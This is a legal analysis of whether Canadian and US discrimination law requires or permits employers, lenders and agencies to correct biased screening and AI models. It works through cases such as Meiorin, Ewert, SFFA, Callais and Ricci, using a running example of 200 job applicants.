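In the example with 200 applicants, group B could point to its lower selection rate and to the input that mismeasures its members. The employer could probably show that it uses the model to find good employees and honestly thinks the model works. But if the employer could replace the faulty input at modest cost and predict performance just as well, it would struggle to show that the input was reasonably necessary. It would then have to correct the model, whether or not it wanted to run a special program. Some loss of accuracy or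 extra expense would not excuse it, since only undue hardship does. The two groups' selection rates could still differ if the employer could justify whatever caused the remaining gap.

*Meiorin* also gives employers a strong practical reason to test their models across groups. An employer that has never compared the results for men and women can hardly show that it looked for a less discriminatory standard. But the claimant must first establish the adverse effect, which is difficult if nobody has tested the tool.

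### *Ewert* and the duty to test

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences, began complaining in April 2000 about the tools that Canada's federal prison service used to assess him. At trial he challenged five of them, including a psychopathy checklist and several tools for estimating the risk of further violent or sexual offences. Researchers had developed and tested the tools mainly on non-Indigenous people. The service had considered some of the results when setting his security classification, deciding whether to recommend parole and refusing him escorted absences from prison.

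The Supreme Court decided *Ewert v. Canada* in 2018. The psychologist Stephen Hart had testified for Ewert that the tools were more likely than not to work somewhat differently for Indigenous people. Hart could not say how large the difference was, and thought it might be tolerable or profound. The prison service had known about the concern since 2000 but had not studied these tools. It had studied some other tools and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners.

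All nine judges rejected Ewert's two Charter claims. His equality claim under section 15 failed because he had shown that the tools might be less accurate for Indigenous prisoners, but not that they overestimated those prisoners' risk or led to harsher treatment. His claim under section 7, which protects life, liberty and security of the person, failed because doubts about the tools' accuracy did not prove that using them had no rational connection to predicting who would reoffend.

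Ewert won under a statute, the Corrections and Conditional Release Act, which requires the prison service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about offenders is as accurate as possible. The Court held, seven to two, that the service had breached this duty. The question was whether the service had done enough to find out if the tools gave wrong results, so Ewert did not have to prove that they did. Justice Wagner, writing for the majority, relied partly on another provision of the Act, which requires correctional practices to respect cultural differences and respond to the needs of Indigenous people. The government argued that the tools were valuable because they were more objective than a clinician's judgment, but Wagner considered this all the more reason to check that they worked.

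Justices Rowe and Côté thought the duty required the service only to keep accurate records, including records of a prisoner's test scores. Under their reading, the service could have relied on a correctly recorded score from an unreliable test.

To keep using the tools, the service had to at least research whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners. Depending on the results, it might have to stop using them for those prisoners or change how it used them. Ewert received only a declaration that the service had breached its duty. The Court did not order the service to stop using the tools, nor did it overturn any decision the service had made about him.

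*Ewert* is strong authority for testing tools across groups, but the duty it enforced comes from a statute about prisons, and a private lender could reasonably argue that no such provision applies to it. The decision's reasoning about who is responsible applies more widely. The prison service had to check tools such as the Hare psychopathy checklist even though it had not invented them, and an employer that buys a screening model should not expect to avoid responsibility by blaming the vendor.

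The Charter part of the decision gives agencies an incentive not to research their tools. The prison service had done no research, and the resulting lack of evidence helped it defeat the equality claim. Ewert's equality claim might have failed even under the majority's more generous approach in *Kanyinda*. A lack of affordable childcare would clearly burden women more than men, but nobody knew whether the prison tools overestimated or underestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners. Wagner pointed out that an inaccurate tool could err in either direction.

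### Is a model correction a program?

A developer who corrects a model may be running a special program or complying with the duty not to discriminate. The New Brunswick Human Rights Commission describes special programs as measures that give preference to groups known to lack equal opportunities. Replacing an input that mismeasures group B does not fit this description well, because it gives B's members no preference over equally able members of group A.

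*Ewert* supports treating such a repair as compliance. The Court suggested that the prison service might have to modify its use of the tools for Indigenous prisoners, but it presented this as a way to meet the duty of accuracy and never mentioned ameliorative programs. *Meiorin* also supports this reading, since an employer that sets a standard reflecting differences between groups may simply be doing what the justification test requires.

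Other corrections go further. Suppose replacing the faulty input changes the number of interviews from 50 for A and 30 for B to 45 and 35. The employer then raises the scores of everyone in B until each group gets 40. B gains the first five interviews because its members were measured properly, and the next five because the employer chose to offset a gap that had other causes. The employer could defend the first change as compliance, but would probably need section 14 or 16 to defend the second, unless the remaining gap came from another requirement that the employer could not justify.

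This division is an inference from the case law. *Ewert* and *Meiorin* concerned uncorrected standards, and *Horne* concerned an openly restricted job posting, so none of them decided how to classify a correction to a biased system. Under the Canadian Human Rights Act, the federal commission could settle the matter without waiting for a lawsuit by issuing a guideline on how a provision applies to a class of cases. Such a guideline binds the commission and the tribunal members who hear those complaints.

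The classification affects what the employer has to prove. To rely on a special program, it must show what the program was designed to do, so it should have recorded its purpose when it made the change. A company that adjusted its model only to improve profits, and later discovered that this helped women, would have trouble calling the adjustment a program for women. Motive would matter much less if the employer was complying with a duty to fix a discriminatory standard, because the standard is fixed even if the employer acted only to avoid being sued.

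The evidence of disadvantage would differ too. For a program, the employer would want evidence about the group's position in the relevant field, such as the workforce analysis in *Horne*. The Ontario Human Rights Commission gives the example of a government job program for people under 25, supported by national statistics on youth unemployment. For a repair, the most useful evidence would come from the model itself, such as a test showing that an input underestimates the performance of B's members. Unemployment statistics would not show that the input was faulty, and one faulty model may be weak evidence that a group is disadvantaged across the labour market.

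The employer must also connect the correction to its goal, and here the duty to avoid adverse effects can be harder to meet than the test for a special program. A special program designed to help a group may qualify even if it achieves less than its designers hoped, at least where the statute does not require likely success. But a sincere attempt does not satisfy the duty to avoid adverse effects if the unjustified barrier remains. If an employer collects more records from B and retrains its model but the gap stays the same, it might be able to defend the retraining against a complaint from A, yet still lose a complaint from B about the model.

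If a repair is called a special program, managers may also believe that they can drop it when budgets or politics change, because special programs are generally voluntary. Dropping it would be unlawful if the correction was necessary to stop the model from discriminating. But section 16's permission to collect group data refers specifically to special programs, which gives a federally regulated company a reason to use that label. The sensible course is to document both the fault in the model and the disadvantage that the correction is meant to reduce, and to argue that the correction is needed to comply with the law or, in the alternative, that it is a special program.

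### What current rules require of AI users

Federal rules for government AI mostly treat bias as a quality control issue. The main instrument is the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which applies to systems that make or support administrative decisions. The directive covers about 97 institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A tool that screens résumés for government jobs falls under the directive even if an official makes the final choice. Some bodies, including the Canada Revenue Agency, do not have to follow the directive, though the Charter still binds them.

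The directive's 2023 version required departments to develop processes to test data and models for unintended bias before launch and to monitor the results afterwards. It listed these requirements under "Quality assurance", along with checks that the data was accurate and up to date. This placement fits the view that repairing a faulty model is ordinary compliance. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments also test for infringements of human rights, and take corrective action when complaints or monitoring revealed problems. The government amended the directive in June 2025, and its *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger testing and monitoring among the improvements.

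Departments must also publish an impact assessment, which they complete by answering the 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. They must describe how the system uses protected characteristics, how it performs for people with different identities, and what they have done to reduce bias. They must also consult their lawyers before developing or buying the system. A department that used ethnicity to correct a model would therefore have to disclose this and get legal advice on it, but the tool does not forbid using ethnicity this way.

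Correcting a system can trigger a new assessment. The Government of Canada requires an updated assessment after significant modifications, but exempts retraining that does not significantly affect how the system functions. Fine-tuning to reduce bias would probably count as significant if it changed which applicants reached the interview stage, since changing the outcome is its purpose. The directive is internal policy that the Treasury Board enforces through administrative measures, so a rejected applicant would still need to bring a discrimination claim under the Charter or the Canadian Human Rights Act.

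For organisations outside the federal government, the guidance is mostly voluntary. In 2024, the Ontario commission and the Law Commission of Ontario published a human rights impact assessment for AI that both public bodies and private companies can use. An organisation using it first checks whether its system treats people differently on protected grounds, then whether any difference is permissible, and then turns to mitigation. This order is useful for corrections because it allows for lawful differences in treatment.

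Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (December 2025) sets the most detailed technical requirements. This national standard is voluntary and covers only disability. An organisation that adopts it must avoid biased proxies and labels, report results separately for people with disabilities, and "validate and tune" its systems so that they are comparably accurate, reliable and robust for this group. Such tuning is a corrective intervention, but it aims for equal performance rather than equal selection rates.

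The standard also recognises that better data has limits, because disabilities vary so much that many people with disabilities will remain outliers even in a dataset that represents them proportionally. Organisations that follow the standard therefore may not subject people with disabilities to AI-assisted decisions unless those people give informed consent and have access to an equivalent alternative. For a job applicant whose speech a video-interview model scores badly, the alternative could be an interview with a person, which is close to the individual accommodation that *Meiorin* requires.

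## What counts as discrimination in the United States after SFFA?

A Canadian government department can defend a correction that favours a disadvantaged group by showing the correction's purpose, but a US public agency that corrects a model by race cannot rely on purpose in the same way. The Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution guarantees everyone "the equal protection of the laws", and courts uphold a racial classification only if it passes a test called strict scrutiny.

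### Why a good purpose does not lower the standard

Chief Justice John Roberts restated the test for government use of race in the US Supreme Court's *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2023), or SFFA. The government must show that it uses race to further a compelling interest, and that doing so is narrowly tailored, meaning necessary, to achieve it. Canada's *Kapp* test is much easier to pass, since it requires only that the government could rationally think its program would help.

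Courts apply strict scrutiny to well-meant programs for two reasons. The first is that the Equal Protection Clause protects individuals. Justice Lewis Powell wrote in 1978 that its guarantee cannot mean one thing for one person and something else for a person of another colour. The second is distrust of official judgment. In 1944, the Court upheld the internment of Japanese Americans because it accepted the government's claim of military urgency, and Roberts treated that mistake as a warning against relaxing the test. Although the internment harmed a minority, the warning is relevant to programs that help minorities because the judges who allowed the internment also thought the government had good reasons.

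Courts apply strict scrutiny to classifications by race and national origin. They apply a less demanding test to classifications by sex, which must be substantially related to an important objective, and a far weaker test to those by age and disability. A city therefore has more constitutional room to correct a model's bias against women than to correct its bias against Black applicants.

The Supreme Court's *City of Richmond v. J. A. Croson Co* (1989) is the leading case on the evidence needed for a racial remedy. Richmond, Virginia, required prime contractors on city construction projects to subcontract at least 30% of each contract's value to minority-owned businesses. A business from anywhere in the country qualified if Black, Spanish-speaking, Asian, Indian, Eskimo or Aleut citizens owned at least 51% of it. The city called the plan remedial. Its main evidence was that half of Richmond's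 residents were Black, while minority businesses had received less than 1% of the city's prime construction contracts.

The Court struck down the plan because general statistics about inequality were not enough to justify it, the city had not looked into race-neutral methods, and the 30% goal did not correspond to any measured injury. Most residents of any race are not qualified contractors, so the city should have compared the number of qualified minority contractors with the number who got work. If that comparison had shown a large gap, a court could have inferred that someone was excluding them. Even then, the Court expected the city to act against those who discriminated, and thought a narrowly tailored racial preference might be necessary only "in the extreme case".

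For a public employer with a biased screening model, the difference between selection rates of 50% and 30% would be about as persuasive as Richmond's population figures. The employer would need to compare equally qualified applicants from both groups, and try replacing the faulty input before it considered anyone's race. A good audit could produce stronger evidence than Richmond had, because it can measure how far the model underestimates members of group B. But the employer would also have to show that the model's errors amounted to illegal discrimination. Because the Constitution prohibits only intentional discrimination, an employer that had never meant to disadvantage anyone would have to argue that it had violated a statute.

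### What the universities did wrong

Harvard and the University of North Carolina (UNC) considered race at several stages of admissions. At Harvard, a first reader scored each applicant in six categories and could consider race in the overall score. Regional subcommittees also considered race, and the full committee of 40 began its deliberations by discussing the racial breakdown of the applicants. In a final round called the "lop", the committee decided whom to cut from its provisional list by considering only race, eligibility for financial aid, recruited athlete status and family ties to Harvard. At UNC, readers could give an applicant a substantial "plus" for race.

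The universities said they needed these systems to obtain the educational benefits of diversity, an interest the Supreme Court had accepted in *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003). Students for Fair Admissions, a nonprofit, sued both universities, and the Court ruled for it by 6 to 3 in the UNC case and 6 to 2 in the Harvard case.

The majority first found the universities' goals too vague to review. No court could tell when Harvard had trained enough future leaders, or when the exchange of ideas at UNC had become robust. By contrast, a court can ask whether temporarily separating prisoners will prevent violence, or whether back pay has compensated a worker for discrimination. A developer is in a better position than the universities on this point, because a court can check whether a correction has reduced a model's error rate for group B.

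The racial categories were also too crude for the universities' purposes. They put East and South Asians together, left "Hispanic" poorly defined and had no place for Middle Eastern applicants. When a justice asked how UNC classified applicants from countries such as Jordan and Iran, its lawyer did not know. Developers who use similar categories would be open to the same criticism, especially if they have to guess people's race, as many lenders do.

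The Court also held that race may never count against an applicant. A lower court had found that Harvard's use of race reduced the number of Asian Americans it admitted by 11.1%. Harvard argued that favouring applicants for their race did not penalise others, just as favouring good violinists did not penalise everyone else. Roberts rejected this because admissions are "zero-sum", so an advantage for some applicants is a disadvantage for others. The same is true of the employer's 80 interview places. A clinic that can add appointments can help some patients without disadvantaging others, but the ruling does not establish that a racial classification would escape strict scrutiny in that case.

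The majority's third objection was that giving weight to race alone is stereotyping, because it assumes that students of one race think alike. A developer who raises every B applicant's score assumes instead that the model underestimated all of them by roughly the same amount. That assumption rests on measurement, but an applicant whom the model assessed correctly would still get the bonus, and a court might object that the developer had judged people by their group's average.

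Finally, the programs had no end date. At Harvard, Black students had made up between 10.0% and 11.7% of those admitted for each of the classes of 2009 to 2018. The majority saw this steady share as evidence of racial balancing, which the Constitution forbids, and held that regular reviews could not replace an end date. A fairness constraint that requires equal selection rates for racial groups is open to the same objection because it is designed to hold proportions steady for as long as the model runs. A correction for one faulty input can at least end when the developer finds a better input.

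Outside university admissions, Roberts wrote, the Court's precedents had recognised only two interests that could justify using race. One is remedying specific, identified discrimination that violated the Constitution or a statute, and the other is preventing imminent and serious danger in prisons, such as a race riot. The Court did not decide whether military academies have a distinct interest that could justify it. A public hospital that uses race to predict cancer more accurately has neither interest, so it would have to persuade a court to accept accurate diagnosis as a new one, or show that its use of race is not a classification that requires strict scrutiny.

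The ruling still lets universities consider what applicants say about how race has affected their lives, if any advantage is tied to a quality such as courage or to what the applicant can contribute. Universities may not use essays to recreate the race-based admissions that the ruling struck down. By the same reasoning, a public university could presumably use a language model that gives credit for perseverance, including perseverance in the face of racism, but not one tuned to reward any mention of being Black.

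### The dissents' case for race-conscious remedies

Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in SFFA that the framers of the Fourteenth Amendment did not intend it to be colour-blind. Congress had rejected wording that would have prohibited all racial distinctions. In the same years, it funded the Freedmen's Bureau, which educated about 100,000 students a year, nearly all of them Black. President Andrew Johnson vetoed the bill expanding the Bureau, partly because it helped a particular class of citizens, and Congress overrode the veto.

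Justice Clarence Thomas, who joined the majority, replied that "freedmen" described people's legal history, not their race. This is a fair answer about the Freedmen's Bureau, but it does not explain why Congress also set aside money in 1866 for "destitute colored women and children" whether or not they had been enslaved. Sotomayor's examples are good evidence that Congress thought it could help Black people as such, but weaker evidence that it would have let a state university rank competing applicants by race, since none of these laws did anything similar.

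Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's dissent was mainly about the present effects of past policy. Between 1934 and 1968, 98% of the mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration went to white Americans. In 2019, the median white family had about $188,000 in wealth and the median Black family about $24,000. Jackson argued that if government created such gaps by using race, requiring people to ignore race now will preserve them. The majority answered that the Court had rejected this argument since 1978, because societal discrimination has no measurable limit and remedying it burdens people who did nothing wrong.

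Even after a lender repairs every input to its model that mismeasures Black applicants, those applicants may still get fewer loans because they have less wealth. Jackson's argument supports correcting this gap, much as *Kapp* would let a Canadian government do. Under the majority's approach, a public lender could not use race to correct it without identifying the illegal discrimination it was remedying.

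### Who has to follow the ruling

SFFA directly governs public bodies and private organisations that receive federal money. Harvard is private, but it accepts federal funds, so it must comply with Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits race discrimination in federally funded programs. The Court followed its earlier decisions that a funded institution violates Title VI when it does something that would violate the Equal Protection Clause. A private hospital that receives federal funds and adjusts patients' scores by race could therefore face strict scrutiny. Title VI generally does not cover hiring unless the main purpose of the funding is to provide jobs.

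Private employers are subject instead to Title VII. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Thomas, argued in his SFFA concurrence that Title VI and Title VII are both stricter than the Constitution. As he reads Title VI, an institution may not intentionally treat one person worse than another because of race, even for a benign reason, and Title VII uses essentially the same words. On this reading, a private employer could not defend a racial preference even by showing a compelling interest. The concurrence does not bind lower courts, but it shows how SFFA's reasoning could extend to private employers without a change in the Constitution's scope.

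The main obstacle is *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979). At a Kaiser Aluminum plant in Louisiana, fewer than 2% of the skilled craft workers were Black, compared with 39% of the local workforce. Kaiser and the union reserved half of the places in a new training program for Black employees until the two percentages roughly matched. Brian Weber, a white employee who did not get a place, sued under Title VII. The US Supreme Court upheld the plan because it was meant to open jobs that had long been closed to Black workers. It was also temporary, left half the places for white workers and did not cause anyone to lose a job.

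The Court extended this reasoning to sex in *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987). A California county agency had promoted Diane Joyce to road dispatcher over Paul Johnson, who had scored slightly higher in an interview. No woman held any of the agency's 238 skilled craft positions. The agency considered sex as one factor among several, and Johnson kept his existing job.

SFFA did not overrule either decision, so lower courts must still follow them, but an employer would be unwise to rely on them to justify a correction. *Weber* relied more on the purpose of Title VII than on its wording, and the current Court gives priority to the wording. The decisions would also be a poor fit for many model corrections, because they allow an employer to address a conspicuous imbalance in traditionally segregated jobs, whereas a screening model can underestimate Black applicants even at a company whose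 workforce is already balanced. Title VII separately prohibits employers from adjusting employment test scores by race or sex.

### Easier claims for majority-group plaintiffs

Two recent decisions about Title VII have made it easier to challenge a correction. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), a police sergeant said the department had transferred her out of its intelligence division because she was a woman. Her rank and pay stayed the same, but she lost a regular schedule and the use of an unmarked car. The Court held that an employee who challenges a transfer must show some harm to the terms or conditions of employment, but the harm need not be significant. The ruling matters most when an employer uses a model to assign shifts, training or projects, since lower courts had often dismissed complaints about such decisions as too minor.

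In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), a heterosexual woman said her employer had denied her a promotion and then demoted her because of her sexual orientation. Some lower courts had required plaintiffs from majority groups to provide additional evidence that their employer was the unusual one that discriminates against the majority. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this requirement because Title VII gives every individual the same protection. A white or male applicant who objects to a correction therefore has to prove discrimination the same way as anyone else.

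Plaintiffs who allege race discrimination can also use section 1981, which descends from the Civil Rights Act of 1866. It gives everyone the same right to make and enforce contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens". Sotomayor cited this wording in SFFA as proof that Congress was not colour-blind, but the Court has held since 1976 that section 1981 protects white people too. It applies to private lenders and to employers of any size, and does not cap damages. But it does not cover sex discrimination, and the plaintiff must show that the outcome would have been different but for race. In 2024, a federal appeals court relied on section 1981 to block a venture capital fund's grant contest for businesses owned by Black women.

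Part of this causal question may be unusually easy to answer in a case about a model. In the Harvard case, experts had to estimate how race affected admissions. An employer that still has both versions of its screening model can run them on the same 200 applicants and see which members of group A lost interviews. The plaintiffs could ask for that list, but they would still have to show that they lost interviews because of race rather than because the employer repaired a bad measurement.

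### Louisiana's second majority-Black district

An agency may want to correct its model by race because it fears the uncorrected model is illegal. The Supreme Court's *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) concerned a similar dilemma in voting law. After the 2020 census, Louisiana adopted a congressional map in which Black voters were a majority in only one of six districts, although about a third of the state's population was Black. A federal judge found that the map probably violated section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which prohibits voting practices that result in a denial or abridgement of the right to vote because of race.

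Louisiana expected the judge to impose a map if it did nothing, so it drew a second majority-Black district. The district stretched about 250 miles from Shreveport to Baton Rouge, partly to protect the state's most prominent Republican members of Congress. A different group of voters then sued, arguing that the state had sorted them by race. On April 29, 2026, the Court agreed with them, 6 to 3.

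Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, accepted that complying with section 2 can be a compelling interest. But under his narrow reading, section 2 had never required a second district, so Louisiana had no justification for using race. He called the state's attempt to satisfy the judge "understandable" but found it unconstitutional.

The narrow reading came from the Fifteenth Amendment, which prohibits race discrimination in voting and lets Congress enforce that prohibition. Because the amendment covers only intentional discrimination, Alito reasoned, Congress cannot use it to prohibit mere disparate impact. Section 2 therefore applies only when the evidence supports a "strong inference" that the state intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race. According to the Court, someone who challenges a map must now:

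- offer an alternative map, drawn without using race, that meets all of the state's legitimate goals equally well, including its partisan goals;
- show that voters divide by race in a way that party loyalty does not explain; and
- concentrate on present-day intentional discrimination, since older discrimination and its lasting effects carry much less weight.

The challengers to Louisiana's first map failed on every point. For example, Julia Letlow, a Republican incumbent, would probably have lost her seat under their alternative maps.

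Computers were important to this reasoning. Alito described a map as the output of an algorithm whose parameters are the state's lawful goals, such as compact districts or safe seats for incumbents. Minority voters are entitled to whatever chance of electing their candidates those parameters produce. He thought the new requirements were manageable because experts can generate thousands or millions of maps, so a challenger can easily find a better one if it exists. In his example of a strong inference, a state's algorithm produces many maps with majority-minority districts, and the state rejects them all without a legitimate reason. A court could then hold the state liable without working out what its legislators were thinking.

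Justice Elena Kagan's dissent accused the majority of turning section 2 from a law about results into a law about motives, although Congress had amended it in 1982 to do the reverse. She imagined a circular district that is 90% Black, in the middle of a state that is otherwise 90% white. Black residents vote mostly for Democrats and white residents for Republicans. The state cuts the circle into six slices, attaches each to a white district and says it wants six safe Republican seats. No alternative map can achieve that goal and also keep the Black district, so the challenge fails under the majority's test.

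Alito denied that challengers must prove intent and said the Court had not considered a state's partisan goals in this kind of case before. But he did not explain how Black voters in Kagan's example could win. Her practical objection is strong wherever race and party are closely linked, because a state can choose a neutral goal that makes the required comparison impossible.

Only part of this reasoning applies to AI systems. Congress regulates private employers mainly through its power over commerce, so the limits of the Fifteenth Amendment do not determine what it can require of them. Drawing a district also differs from rejecting a job applicant, and employers have no equivalent of a state's freedom to seek partisan advantage. Kagan thought that *Callais* added little to equal protection law, because she read its only Fourteenth Amendment holding to be that using race to draw districts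 requires a compelling interest, which the Court had said many times before.

The decision is most relevant to a public agency that corrects its model by race to avoid being sued. Louisiana acted after a federal judge had ruled against it, and still lost because the Supreme Court later disagreed with the judge about what the statute required. An agency that relies on an internal audit would have less support than Louisiana did. Under Title VII, *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) governs how much evidence of likely liability an employer needs before making a similar correction.

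### Neutral means of widening access

This gives agencies a strong reason to look for methods that do not classify anyone by race. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in SFFA that governments and universities can still undo the effects of past discrimination through many such methods. But the majority warned that they cannot do indirectly what they cannot do directly. Kavanaugh's statement suggests that an agency may adopt a race-neutral rule to help a racial group, but the majority's warning could mean that this purpose makes the rule unlawful.

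The best-known test of the question is *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board*, about a selective public high school in Virginia. In 2020, the school board abolished the entrance exam, reserved places for the top students at each of the county's middle schools, and gave credit for circumstances such as poverty or learning English as a second language. The officials who assessed applications did not know the applicants' race. Asian Americans' share of admission offers fell from 73% to 54%, and the shares of Black and Hispanic students rose.

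A group of parents argued that the board had chosen the new rules to reduce the number of Asian American students. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2023. It found no proof that the board intended to harm Asian Americans, and no disparate impact on them, because their share of offers was larger than their share of applications. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, which leaves the decision standing but does not endorse it. Justices Alito and Thomas objected that the appeals court's reasoning would allow intentional discrimination against any group that still did well overall.

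Their objection identifies a weakness in the appeals court's view of impact. In the interview example, A's applicants could lose ten places and still have half the interviews, matching their half of the applications. That would not excuse an employer that chose a new input to take places from A. But the objection is much weaker against the finding on intent. Under a test the Court adopted in 1979, a neutral rule is intentionally discriminatory only if the government chose it because of its harm to a group, not merely in spite of that harm. Alito himself repeated in *Callais* that a state may pursue a lawful political goal even if it knows how its map will affect Black voters. Similarly, a school board can know that its new rules will change the racial mix without adopting them to exclude anyone.

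The US Justice Department took a stricter view in its July 2025 guidance for recipients of federal funds. The department treats a neutral criterion as an unlawful proxy if an organisation chooses it because it correlates with race, or to favour a racial group. Its examples include requiring job applicants to show "cultural competence" and recruiting in particular areas because of their racial composition. The guidance does not bind courts, and it goes further than any Supreme Court decision. It is also hard to reconcile with Kavanaugh's opinion, because a government trying to undo the effects of racial discrimination will naturally choose measures that help the people who suffered from it. But organisations that depend on federal money may still comply to avoid the risk of losing it.

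For AI developers, the disagreement matters most when they choose between models that don't use race as an input. A hospital that switches from predicting patients' costs to predicting their chronic conditions can say that cost was a poor measure of medical need, which would be a good reason to switch even if all the patients were white. A hospital that builds ten equally accurate models and picks the one with the smallest racial gap would have more trouble defending its choice, because race explains it. That choice would probably be lawful under the appeals court's reasoning in *Coalition for TJ*, unless the hospital meant to harm white patients, but it could count as discrimination under the Justice Department's guidance.

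## Does US disparate-impact law still require or excuse correction?

An employer that builds ten equally accurate models and picks the one with the smallest racial gap may be doing what disparate-impact law requires. In theory, the risk of liability for keeping a skewed model could also excuse correcting it, since an employer sued by members of one group could answer that it was trying not to discriminate against another. The Supreme Court accepts this defense only in narrow circumstances, and since 2025 the federal government has tried to remove disparate-impact liability wherever it can.

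### The three stages of a claim

The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Until Title VII took effect in 1965, a North Carolina power company kept Black employees in its lowest-paid department. It then required a high school diploma or aptitude tests for entry to the better departments. About 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees who had joined before the rules changed did the work well without meeting the new requirements. The Court held that Title VII prohibits such requirements, whatever the employer's intent, unless they are related to job performance. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

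At the first stage, the claimant normally has to tie the disparity to one practice, but may challenge a whole decision process if its parts cannot be separated for analysis. This exception helps people rejected by a model whose inputs interact. Under guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate.

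In the example with 200 applicants, B's selection rate is 0.60 times A's, so the model fails the four-fifths rule. Replacing the input that mismeasures B would change the interviews from 50 for A and 30 for B to 45 and 35. The ratio would then be 0.78, still just short of the required 0.80. The employer would pass only if B got at least 36 of the 80 interviews.

Courts also ask whether chance could explain the gap. If the model treated the groups alike, a split of 50 to 30 would arise less than 1% of the time, but a split of 45 to 35 would arise more than 10% of the time. So the repaired model fails the rule of thumb even though its remaining gap could easily be due to chance. Conversely, a ratio of 0.95 on a large hiring platform passes the rule, but the gap may be far too consistent to be due to chance.

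The employer can't offset the gap later by hiring more of the B applicants who reach the interview. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Court held that a balanced final result does not excuse a discriminatory test at an earlier stage.

At the second stage, the employer usually relies on a validation study to justify the practice. The study compares people's scores with their later performance, so it is only as reliable as the measure of performance. If supervisors underrate Black employees, a model trained on their ratings will look valid in any study that uses the same ratings.

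At the third stage, the claimant has to identify a less discriminatory alternative, whereas in Canada the employer is expected under *Meiorin* to have looked for one.

### New Haven's discarded exams

The leading case on disparate impact as an excuse for correction is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city had paid a consulting firm $100,000 to design the exams. The firm interviewed officers and rode along with them, deliberately oversampled minority firefighters when it studied the jobs, and put two minority members on every three-person panel for the oral exam.

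On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed, compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates. The Black pass rate was 0.54 times the white rate, slightly worse than B's ratio in the interview example. The city had to fill each vacancy from the three highest scorers, so no Black candidate was eligible for an immediate promotion to either rank. The city discarded the results after some firefighters threatened to sue if it used them and others threatened to sue if it didn't.

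Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued the city. A trial judge found no racial discrimination because the city had discarded everyone's results and promoted nobody. The Supreme Court reversed, 5 to 4. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that the city had rejected the results because the higher-scoring candidates were white, which is disparate treatment unless the city had a valid defence. A developer therefore cannot assume that withdrawing a model for everyone avoids a disparate-treatment claim.

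The city argued that a good-faith fear of disparate-impact liability was a sufficient defence. Kennedy instead required a "strong basis in evidence" that the employer would have been liable if it had not acted. The employer does not have to prove an actual violation, because the Court thought that requiring such proof would discourage voluntary compliance. But it needs much more than a statistical gap. New Haven's figures were enough for the first stage of a disparate-impact claim, but the Court called them "far from a strong basis in evidence" because the city also needed evidence that it would lose at the second or third stage.

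The city had little such evidence. Its most useful witness, a consultant who competed with the exam's designer, had not studied the exam in detail and called it reasonably good. He thought simulated emergencies might work better than written tests, but other evidence indicated that the city could not have used them in time. The city also pointed out that weighting the oral exam more heavily would have helped Black candidates, but it had no evidence that the new weights would identify good officers equally well.

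Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued in dissent that an employer should need only good cause to believe that a test would fail the business-necessity requirement. She pointed out that the exam's weights, 60% written and 40% oral, came from a union contract rather than a study of what officers do, which is a serious criticism. Under her standard of proof, an unexplained weight in a screening model might justify a correction, but under Kennedy's, the employer would first have to test whether another weight predicts performance as well.

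For the 200 applicants, repairing the faulty input is easier to defend under *Ricci* than equalising the results. An audit showing that the input underestimates B's members is evidence that the input is not job-related, and a replacement that predicts performance equally well is a less discriminatory alternative. Together they could give the employer the strong basis in evidence that New Haven lacked. They would not support raising B's scores until each group gets 40 interviews, because the employer would have no evidence that the remaining gap was unlawful. Title VII's ban on adjusting test scores by race, added by the 1991 Act, also has no exception for employers that fear a disparate-impact suit.

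The *Ricci* majority said that if Black firefighters later sued New Haven over the exam, the city could defend itself by citing the strong evidence that discarding the results would have been disparate treatment. Michael Briscoe, a Black firefighter, had the highest oral score among the lieutenant candidates but ranked 24th overall. He sued over how the exam weighted its sections, and in 2011 a federal appeals court allowed the suit to proceed despite *Ricci*.

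### Redesigning a test before its next use

Kennedy also wrote that Title VII lets an employer consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Once the employer has set its criteria and people have taken the test, it may not throw out their results because of race. The firefighters had studied for months, and Frank Ricci, who is dyslexic, had spent more than $1,000 on materials and on paying a neighbour to record them.

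Pauline Kim reads the decision as a limit on taking results away from people who have earned them. On that reading, an employer would be free to change a model for future applicants. On a broader reading, the problem was the city's motive, and an employer that rejects a draft model because too few Black applicants pass has the same motive, even if nobody has applied yet. Kim's reading fits the passage on test design much better, because an employer can hardly design a test to be fair to every race without considering how each race is likely to do. But the passage leaves open how far the employer may go, and the Court was not reviewing a redesigned test.

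The line between design and use is also less clear for a model than for an exam, because an employer may score applicants every day and retrain the model every month. If the employer finds a gap in March and changes the model for April's applicants, it resembles a city writing its next exam. If it rescores March's applicants because too many of those selected were white, its position is much closer to New Haven's. Applicants who did not prepare for a model have a weaker claim to rely on it than firefighters who studied for three months, but Title VII would still prohibit rejecting them because of their race.

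Testing before launch is therefore safer. It also produces better evidence, because a developer can record, before any named person stands to gain or lose, why it removed an input and how the replacement performed.

### Scalia's warning and race-neutral remedies

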